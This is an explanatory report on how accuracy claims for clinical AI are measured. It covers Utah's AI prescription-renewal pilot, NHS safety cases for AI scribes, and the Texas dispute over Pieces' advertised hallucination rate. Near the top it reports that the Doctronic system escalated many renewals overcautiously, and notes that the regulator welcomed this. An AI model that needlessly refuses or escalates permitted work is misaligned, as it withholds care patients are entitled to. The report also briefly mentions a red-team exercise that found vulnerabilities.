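Counting both kinds of decision, doctors agreed with the AI about 85% of the time. The 87 overcautious escalations took up patients' time and cost the company doctors' fees, while a mistaken renewal could keep someone on a drug that is harming them. A single agreement rate weighs these two kinds of disagreement equally, but the contract requires Doctronic to report the two rates separately.

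TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the disputed 9% of renewals, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result confirming that the drug was still suitable. A second doctor reviewed those cases and thought most of the renewals were fine. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the rate from 91% to 97%. Neither rate would have been high enough to pass Legion's first stage, though Legion's drug list is much narrower and its doctors may count disagreements differently.

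The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. If two doctors each independently agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations, and one approval were enough, the combined rate would be above 99% even though the AI was the same. A fairer check would also send the second doctor some of the renewals that the first approved, since a tired or hurried reviewer can miss real problems as well as flag false ones.

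The figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. There is no evidence that the doctors skewed their answers, and they objected to a fair number of decisions. But they judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might have had no way to notice if it failed to ask about a symptom. Outside doctors who interviewed the patients themselves could arrive at a different rate for the same renewals. The Office had started an independent review by August, according to Fierce Healthcare.

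The Office's status page, written about three months into the pilot, gives some evidence on severity. Doctronic had used a published medical risk scale to grade the system's disagreements with doctors, and all the reported cases fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. A red-team exercise, in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave, had found vulnerabilities, but the Office judged them unlikely to harm typical users.

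Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind the percentages. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and at a 97% agreement rate, doctors would have disputed five or six of them. The true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 6%.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. That would reduce the 31%, but a system that escalates less will probably also approve more renewals that a doctor would question. The 91% was measured before any such change, and the agreement does not restart the count of patients after an update. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor quoted by TechTarget, warns of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than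 the tool faced at the start. The Office seems less eager than the company to reduce escalations, and its data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

In August, after seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, either because fewer than 250 patients had used it or because the Office was holding it there. On 12 October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still gave the 91% and 97% figures as the current results. The original contract term ended later that month, though the Office could extend it once by up to a year.

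### Where the advertised 99.2% came from

When the pilot launched, Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic's system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, traces this result to a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of prescription renewals. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

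In those visits, the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its top diagnosis matched in only 81%. The gap could have a harmless explanation, since two similar infections may both call for rest and fluids, but it means that agreement on treatment is an easier test than agreement on diagnosis. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases, which the proposal presents as a point in the AI's favour.

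Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions. An urgent-care doctor deals with a new complaint, whereas someone renewing a heart drug has to know how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure and other medicines have changed since the last visit. In its May memo, the Office says missing records matter most in this kind of chronic care. Doctors disputed 9% of the AI's renewal recommendations at first review, about eleven times the 0.8% mismatch on urgent-care treatment plans.

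### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote to the Office on 20 April to recommend that it suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter. They had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They objected on clinical grounds that each refill is a medical decision in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. They warned that patients who skip this review could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

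The state refused the next day. It argued that the program already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one. Several medical professionals had also vetted the plan before launch. The state invited the Board to examine the agreement and escalation rates as they came in, and complained in a footnote that the Board had acted outside a public meeting. The two sides later set up a joint working group.

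The state's reply is convincing for phase one, but the Board was mostly worried about what happens once doctors no longer check renewals first. The May memo addresses that concern more directly. It concedes that an AI conversation and a dispensing record can't replace a patient's full medical history, but argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no more than that. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. By one estimate in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and without the AI they may run out of pills.

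The memo acknowledges some of the comparison's limits. A pharmacist's emergency refill is a stopgap, and a local pharmacist may know the patient. The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video visit with a doctor. It instead recommended requiring Doctronic only to offer both and document why a patient declines.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. Even a correct renewal can mean that the patient misses a visit at which a doctor would have found something else. The doctors worry about this harm, which an agreement rate would not measure. The commentary also criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation, before the Office began one.

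### Nolla Health's shorter trial

Utah approved three more health AI pilots in October 2026, all of which could eventually run without human review, as Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported. Nolla Health's goes further than Doctronic's in one respect, because its AI issues a patient's first prescription for acne instead of repeating a doctor's choice. The supervised stages are nevertheless shorter, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

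| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |

Even if doctors agreed with all of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 3%, compared with about 1.2% if they agreed with all of the first 250. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments, so a typical mistake should do less harm than a wrong decision about a blood thinner. That may be why the state accepted a smaller sample.

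The Office did tighten other terms. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, provides for outside auditors whom the Office has vetted and requires every party to sign any change to the protocol. Doctronic's contract lets the Office's director approve a change in writing after consulting the licensing division.

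### Who pays for a harmful renewal

Utah's licensing division has agreed not to pursue Doctronic for authorising renewals without a medical licence. It has also agreed not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor relied on the system and had no direct contact with the patient. These promises bind only the regulator, and patients keep every legal remedy they had before. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's agreement the same way. Doctronic also indemnifies the state against claims and losses from the pilot, so the agency should not have to pay if it lets the AI act alone too early.

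Doctronic's own terms of service limited what patients could recover. The version the Office reviewed for its May memo said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the $4 per renewal that Dinsmore reports, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. In the memo, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It addressed the problem in advance in Nolla's contract, which bars Nolla from using its terms to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output and required Nolla to show the Office those terms before launch.

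Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reported in June that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Saag, a practising physician, describes the policy in the post *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* as holding the AI to the same standard of accountability as a doctor. The signed agreement doesn't require Doctronic to carry insurance, so the state has no contractual say over how much the policy pays or what it excludes.

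Malpractice insurance generally pays when the insured is legally liable, but liability for an AI prescriber is unsettled. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it, so liability is fairly clear while a doctor approves every renewal. Once the AI issues renewals without a doctor's prior approval, a patient would have to show that the company owed the same duty as a doctor and that its terms of service did not exclude the claim. Mello told Marketplace that the courts had not worked out who is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

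## AI note-taking in the NHS: the clinical safety case

In England's National Health Service (NHS), a clinician has to approve every consultation note an AI tool writes, however long the tool has been in use. Utah's doctors, by contrast, stop checking every AI renewal once enough patients have gone through the system. The NHS has no national pass mark for accuracy, and the organisation that deploys the tool has to explain in writing why it is safe enough.

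AI note-taking tools, known as ambient scribes, record the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribe it, and use a language model to draft a clinical note. Their clinical safety case is a written assurance case about harm to patients.

### The parts of an assurance case

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking assurance cases by computer, describes their parts. A claim asserts something about the system, such as "the train is safe". Evidence establishes facts that bear on a claim, and an argument connects those facts to the claim. A defeater is a doubt about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. The top claim usually rests on several sub-claims, and the context states the conditions under which it should hold.

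Here is an invented case for one hazard, in which the scribe leaves a drug allergy out of the note and someone later prescribes the drug:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of harm from an allergy missing from the note is acceptable |
| Context | GP appointments with one adult patient and no interpreter; one named version of the product; a clinician approves each note |
| Sub-claim 1 | The draft rarely leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
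| Sub-claim 2 | The clinician notices most of the allergies that the draft leaves out |
| Sub-claim 3 | Later prescribers can usually see the allergy elsewhere in the record |
| Argument | All three safeguards must fail for the same patient before harm occurs, so harm is much rarer than a missing allergy |
| Evidence | A comparison of drafts with transcripts; a trial in which clinicians check drafts with planted omissions; an audit of existing allergy records |

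Trying to defeat this reasonable-looking case exposes a flaw in sub-claim 3. When a patient mentions an allergy for the first time, the record doesn't already contain it, so the sub-claim fails in the situation where it matters most. The deployer could respond by having clinicians enter every new allergy in the record by hand.

Sub-claim 2 is also doubtful, because a missing line is harder to notice than a wrong one. The vendor could make the scribe include a line on allergies in every note, which gives the clinician something to check, but that line can be wrong. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known", which is arguably worse than recording nothing.

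Comparing drafts with transcripts also can't reveal an allergy that is missing from the transcript. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, another simulation, found that one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into its notes and a second carried 12. The invented case excludes appointments with interpreters, which avoids this problem only if clinicians switch the scribe off during those appointments.

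According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a team can answer a defeater with new claims or new evidence, or judge that it doesn't apply. Some doubts remain even then. For example, nobody can show before launch that clinicians will check drafts as carefully in the third year as in the first month. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats such a doubt as a residual risk, which someone has to accept before the system goes live.

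### England's two clinical safety standards

DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Each requires a clinical safety officer and a documented process for managing risks to patients. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* tells deployers they can ask for the manufacturer's safety documents and should receive them.

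The manufacturer may rely on safeguards that only the deployer can provide, such as a clinician reading each draft. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must tell the deployer about these safeguards, and the deployer must assess them and put them in place. If clinicians don't have time to read the drafts, the manufacturer's safety case no longer describes what happens in the clinic.

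Both sides keep a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong. An entry typically gives the hazard, its causes, the possible harm, the existing controls, the initial risk, any further controls and the risk that remains. The entries aren't always comparable. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), a consultancy's blog post, reports that what organisations write about controls "varies enormously", and traces the problem partly to the standard, which doesn't define an "existing control". An organisation that counts clinician review as an existing control will record a lower initial risk than one that counts it as a further control, even if both end up with the same controls.

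A risk matrix combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood to give a risk level. Severity depends partly on how many patients the harm affects. This is a shortened version of the scale used by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, leaving out psychological harm:

| Severity | One patient | Several patients |
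|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity |
| Major | Death or permanent life-changing incapacity | Severe injury, quick recovery expected |
| Considerable | Severe injury, quick recovery expected | Minor injury, slow recovery expected |
| Significant | Minor injury, slow recovery expected | Minor injury, quick recovery expected |
| Minor | Minor injury, quick recovery expected | – |

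A fatal allergic reaction in one patient is therefore major, and a reaction the patient soon recovers from is considerable at most. Likelihood also has five grades, from very low ("negligible or nearly negligible") to very high ("certain or almost certain"), with medium defined only as "possible".

Each deploying organisation decides which risk levels it can accept. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, which provides mental health and learning disability services, has this rule:

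| Risk that remains | When the project may go ahead |
|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Always |
| Significant | If there is evidence that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| High or very high | Exceptionally, if the clinical benefits justify it |

"As low as reasonably practicable" generally means that reducing the risk further would take effort out of proportion to the benefit. The rule has no absolute ceiling, because a large enough benefit can justify even a very high risk. None of the levels corresponds to a particular error rate. (European Union law has its own test of acceptable remaining risk.)

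The clinical safety officer must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. At TEWV, the officer reviews the safety case and recommends whether to go live, but senior management makes the decision and is accountable for it. The trust bars the officer from having delivery targets that could conflict with giving objective safety advice.

The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, before language models could draft a usable note. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 to review them. According to its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, all the groups wanted mandatory standards and found important gaps, including in AI governance, and they consistently thought the enforcement mechanisms were too weak. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital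 clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The 2018 version of DCB0160 was still active in July, and NHS England plans to report on the responses and propose how to revise both standards.

A revision could also change the legal force of the two standards. Health bodies currently have to "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards of this type and allowed it to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

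### What buyers of a scribe have to do

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies this system to scribes. A buyer must appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment, and confirm that the supplier has completed DCB0129. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. These requirements also apply to pilots, which can last up to four months.

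A scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is probably a medical device, so the buyer also has to check its registration with the UK regulator of medicines and devices. Suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse the products. A place on the registry is therefore not independent evidence that a scribe is accurate.

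The guidance tells buyers to ask suppliers for error and omission rates and to define their own measures of accuracy, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate. Buyers must also collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and check whether the scribe works for people with different accents. Templates for hazard logs and safety cases would make this easier. The guidance promised them for early 2026, but in July NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* still listed example hazard logs among the support due during 2026 and 2027.

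NHS England warns buyers that they may be liable for claims arising from a scribe, particularly where they owe the patient a duty of care that they cannot delegate. It advises them to specify the supplier's share of the liability in the contract.

### Errors in 450 notes

The study by Asgari and colleagues is one of the most detailed sources for the error rates that a safety case needs. The researchers ran 18 experiments, varying the prompts and the steps for producing a note. In each experiment, GPT-4 wrote notes for 25 primary care consultations, mostly role-played ones from a public dataset.

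Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error counted as major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

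| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Negations worried the researchers most, partly because they mostly appeared in the treatment plan, where colleagues and patients look for instructions.

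Changing the prompt had large effects in both directions. The numbers here are errors across 25 notes:

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed style rules added to a structured prompt | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Facts extracted from the transcript before drafting | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Successive prompts for notes in a fixed data format | not given | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

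One of the new style rules was to always record whether the patient had drug allergies. The researchers tried extracting facts first, but dropped this step because it made the notes much worse. A vendor that makes a similar change in a routine update could invalidate a safety case, so the case should name the version it covers.

The best results are less certain than they look. A fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be chance. By the method in the first section, zero major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% of notes. The researchers also refined and scored their prompts on the same small set of consultations, which tends to make the best prompt seem better than it is.

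Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best configurations made fewer errors than people do, based on an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the baseline prompts. The 1.47% hallucination rate is also an average over good and bad configurations, so it isn't the error rate of any product. Even so, *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives it as the low end of the range of published hallucination rates, which runs up to 61.6%.

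### From sentences to notes

A clinician approves whole notes, so a rate per sentence is the wrong unit for a safety case. The average note in the study had about 29 sentences and the average transcript about 110. Multiplying each rate by the matching length gives:

- hallucinations per note: 1.47% × 29 ≈ 0.42, of which 0.19 are major
- omissions per note: 3.45% × 110 ≈ 3.8, of which 0.64 are major

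Major hallucinations occur in 0.65% of note sentences, and major omissions in 0.58% of transcript sentences. Because a transcript is much longer than a note, major omissions are more than three times as common per note. The study stresses that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but a patient's note is still more likely to be missing something important than to contain something important that was made up.

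The share of notes with at least one error depends on how the errors are spread across notes. If errors are independent, the chance that all 29 sentences are free of hallucinations is (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 65%. About 35% of notes would then contain a hallucination, and about 17% would contain a major one. Errors that cluster in a few difficult consultations would affect fewer notes. The gap between 1.47% of sentences and 35% of notes matters when a vendor advertises a very low rate, such as the under 1 in 100,000 that the US company Pieces Technologies claimed for its clinical summaries.

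### From errors to harm

Most errors in notes never hurt anyone. Several other things have to go wrong first, and for the allergy hazard, a deployer could set them out like this. All of the shares are invented:

| Step | Share | Cases per million consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Patient mentions a drug allergy | 5% | 50,000 |
| Draft leaves it out | 1% | 500 |
| Clinician doesn't notice | 20% | 100 |
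| Someone prescribes the drug without seeing the allergy elsewhere | 2% | 2 |
| Patient has a severe reaction | 10% | 0.2 |

The error happens 2,500 times as often as the harm. The matrix's severity rating describes the harm, so its likelihood rating must too. Combining the likelihood of a missing allergy with the severity of a fatal reaction would greatly overstate the risk. The score would also fail to reflect the clinician's review, which doesn't change how often the draft is wrong. If clinicians stopped reading the drafts, severe reactions would rise fivefold, to one per million consultations, but a score based on drafting errors would stay the same.

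Asgari and colleagues graded an error's likelihood as very low if it occurred in under 1% of outputs, low up to 10%, medium up to 60%, high up to 90% and very high above that. These bands may help in comparing prompts, but a safety officer shouldn't use them to grade the likelihood of harm. A severe reaction in 0.9% of consultations would count as very low likelihood but would injure 9,000 people over a million consultations. The sample is also too small for the bands, because even 25 notes without an error can't show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, as the low band requires.

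### How often clinicians catch the errors

The whole system depends heavily on clinicians verifying the notes, the third row of the table. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, finds that this verification is the central safeguard in documents that otherwise differ. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, weakens that safeguard.

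The University of California, Davis tested an AI scribe in live use in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations, and 9.3% had details that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), an error posed a serious or imminent risk of harm if left uncorrected. If that rate held for all the notes, about 400 drafts in two months contained such an error.

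The pilot doesn't show how many errors doctors caught. Doctors rated drafts from their own appointments, and a doctor who overlooks an error when checking a note will probably overlook it in the survey too. In a separate sample of 960 notes, 14.9% went into the record unedited. Many of those may have been fine, since doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. The wide variation between doctors more strongly suggests that some checked less carefully than others. On average, one changed 1.9% of the scribe's words and another changed 69.3%, and personal style is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

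British GPs describe similar variation. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 current users, found that 44% of these users noticed errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of their documents, and 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room and when the patient had a complex history, which suggests that a safety case based on simple appointments won't transfer well to a clinic for frail older patients with carers.

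Neither the pilot nor the survey measures what share of the errors clinicians catch. Omissions are probably the easiest to miss, because a fluent note leaves no visible gap where, for example, an allergy should have been recorded. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that AI-drafted notes read fluently but can contain omissions and hallucinations serious enough to change a patient's care.

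The figures would be better if AI scribes recorded what clinicians change and why. The Medical Republic's *The 10% nobody is counting* complains that most corrections are lost once the doctor has made them, and that public material from a major UK trial does not break down errors by type, frequency or clinical risk.

### Confirming evidence and guessed likelihoods

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to justify a system they already want to use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous assurance cases, concedes that this makes confirmation bias a natural concern. A team looking for evidence that an AI scribe is safe will find plenty, since most sentences in most notes are correct. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) adds that without a systematic method, even the search for doubts can become superficial and depend on the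 reviewer.

The likelihood scores make this worse. To choose between "low" and "very low" for the allergy hazard, a safety officer needs all five shares in the table above but may have data for only one. Measuring even that one well is expensive. By the rule of three, showing that drafts omit fewer than one mentioned allergy in 10,000 takes about 30,000 consultations in which an allergy is mentioned and none is omitted. Having two doctors review each note, at the £5 per note that Asgari and colleagues paid each doctor, would cost £300,000. A team that wants to go live therefore has a reason to write "very low" without measuring it.

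Defenders of the method reply that these faults come from how people build safety cases and can be corrected. *Assurance 2.0* considers competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but notes that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. It therefore recommends that the people writing a safety case search for defeaters throughout, and document the search as carefully as they document hazards. They can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe, and see how much of it they can refute.

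This answers the first half of the objection well, because someone assigned to attack the allergy case would soon notice that a newly mentioned allergy isn't elsewhere in the record. But the practice is still immature. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar and Hunter, 2026) describes defeaters as ad hoc, inconsistently described and difficult to review. It proposes a standard form for recording them and tries it out in two case studies.

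Independence is also harder to achieve inside a hospital than to specify in writing. TEWV protects its safety officer from delivery targets, but its chief clinical information officer sits on the risk management team and also acts as the senior management to which that team reports. A separate group decides on cases where the trust has mitigated a high risk, but its members work for the trust, as do all the others.

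A search for defeaters can reveal that the safety case depends on clinicians noticing four out of five allergies missing from notes, but somebody still has to find out whether they do. Logging corrections would count only the errors that clinicians catch, so the deployer would also have to compare a sample of approved notes with the original recordings to count the ones they miss.

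## Pieces Technologies: an advertised hallucination rate of under 1 in 100,000

Measuring rare errors in clinical notes is expensive, so a hospital may rely on its vendor's figure instead. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold AI-written clinical summaries to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably wrong. Pieces denied the allegation, and the two sides settled without a court ruling on the true rate.

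### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

Pieces' software summarizes hospital patients' electronic records for the doctors, nurses and case managers looking after them, whereas the NHS's scribes write up conversations. In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) said the software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 patients, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. The company credited AI checks and human supervision. It also said it guaranteed the rate by contract, but didn't explain in the release what a hospital would get if Pieces missed it.

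A rate of 0.1% is 1 in 1,000, so the figure that Texas later challenged was a hundred times lower. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% as well as the "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same number. A bullet point at the top of the 2023 release gave the rate as "<.001", which a hurried buyer could easily confuse with the later "<.001%".

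The product may have improved that much. In 2023 the chief executive said the error rate was falling rapidly and would soon be below one in a million summaries. The drop could also come from a narrower definition of "severe", or from people correcting more drafts before anyone counted the errors.

### What Texas alleged and what Pieces signed

According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The Attorney General's office found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. The press release doesn't give a corrected rate or explain how investigators tested the advertised one, so outsiders can't judge how strong the state's evidence was.

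Texas relied on its Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection law with civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The buyers were hospitals, but the state still applied the law to marketing between businesses, as Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* points out.

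Pieces paid nothing and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state files with a court for approval. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, signing one is not an admission of a violation, but breaking it later counts as evidence of a violation unless the company can rebut it. The state can reopen the matter at any time, and the assurance does not affect private claims.

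The assurance runs for five years. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* and Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describe its main terms:

- If Pieces advertises a metric or benchmark, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result.
- Alternatively, it can have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.
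- It must not misrepresent the accuracy of its products.
- It must tell customers what kinds of data and models it used in training, what the product is for, and what risks and limitations it knows of or could reasonably know of.
- It must also tell them about misuses that make errors or harm more likely. For a summary tool, one such misuse might be changing a prescription without opening the full record.

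None of these terms sets a maximum error rate. Pieces could advertise 1 in 100,000 again if the claim was true and the company explained what "severe" meant and how it calculated the rate. The auditor option may be less useful to buyers than it sounds, because a hospital could learn that someone had checked the rate without learning which errors it left out.

The assurance also binds the company's successors. In September 2025, Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and used its note-taking technology in a new product, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

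### The company's reply

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Its fullest response is in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), where its main complaint was that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Pieces said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates within a severity-based classification system, and didn't mention the safety of its products. It also said there was no evidence that the public had ever been at risk.

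Pieces also said that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries, and that it had spent several years building one. It described signing the assurance as a way to show leadership and transparency, and said it supported more regulation of clinical AI. It stressed that the five-year limit was unusual and that the attorney general could rescind the assurance after one year if asked.

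This reply is partly persuasive. "Likely inaccurate" is a hedged finding, and the press release, which describes deceived hospitals and endangered Texans, is harsher than the agreement, which is about disclosing metrics. It is also hard to call the figure false when the industry had no agreed meaning of "severe". But for the same reason, a hospital couldn't have known what the figure meant unless Pieces explained it. The company called its system "independently developed", which seems to mean that Pieces developed it on its own, not that an independent body did.

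### How the definition of "severe" changes the rate

Pieces had a good reason to grade errors by severity. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, argues that classifying every statement as a hallucination or not is too simple for real use. A summary that wrongly records that a patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

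The difficulty is that each step up in severity removes most of the errors from the count. Take an invented batch of 100,000 summaries:

| What the vendor counts | Summaries affected | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 5,000 | 5% |
| One that could change the patient's care | 1,000 | 1% |
| One that would probably harm the patient | 50 | 0.05% |
| One that would probably kill or permanently injure the patient | 5 | 0.005% |
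| The same, but still present after a reviewer has checked the draft | 1 | 0.001% |

The product is identical in every row, and a vendor could honestly publish any of the five rates.

Definitions of a major error differ. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Abridge, another vendor of clinical AI, uses "major" only for errors that most clinicians would expect to affect care negatively, or that have a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. An error with a small chance of causing a minor change in treatment would be major under the first definition but probably not the second.

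A hallucination rate also leaves out omissions, such as a missing allergy, however severe they are.

### Reviewers and denominators

Pieces said it achieved its 2023 rate partly through human supervision, so the figure probably excluded errors that reviewers had already fixed. Reporting a residual failure rate this way is reasonable as long as the buyer knows who the reviewers are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 draft summaries contain a severe hallucination and reviewers catch 99 of them. If the vendor employs the reviewers, the hospital receives one bad summary. If the reviewers are the hospital's own doctors, the hospital receives all 100, and the vendor's advertised rate includes corrections the doctors have to make.

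The advertised "1 per 100,000" also needs a unit. Pieces probably meant summaries, because its chief executive stated the one-in-a-million goal in summaries. The 2023 figures give about 14 summaries per patient, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 summaries would affect roughly 1 patient in 7,200. If Pieces meant sentences, and each summary had 30, the same rate would affect about 1 summary in 3,300 and 1 patient in 240.

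In a 2023 release, Pieces compared its rate with studies in which up to 10% of patient records contained serious factual errors. That comparison also mixes units, because a patient record is much longer than a summary and so has many more places for an error.

### The evidence such a claim needs

By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 graded summaries with no severe failures. At five minutes each, grading them would take 25,000 hours of expert time, or more than 12 people working full time for a year. One severe failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 summaries.

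This assumes that the graders never miss anything. If they notice only 80% of severe hallucinations, a clean run has to be a quarter longer, about 375,000 summaries, to support the same claim. False alarms matter too, because at such a low rate a single one can leave the run too short to support the claim.

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare, so grading a random sample of about one in 18 would have been enough. Neither the company's 2023 release nor the attorney general's announcement gives the number of summaries graded. In the 2023 release, a hospital executive said the low percentage of edits by clinicians reinforced the positive response from users. A low percentage of edits is weak evidence about severe errors, since clinicians can leave a wrong summary unedited.

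The University of California, Davis pilot gives a buyer some reason to doubt the advertised rate. In that pilot, 5.3% of rated drafts had a seriously risky error, which is about 5,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The pilot used a different product for a different task, and doctors rated the drafts before correcting them, so the comparison can't show that Pieces was wrong. But the gap is large enough that a hospital should ask for the definition and sample size behind the advertised rate before relying on it.

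### Workado's 98% accuracy

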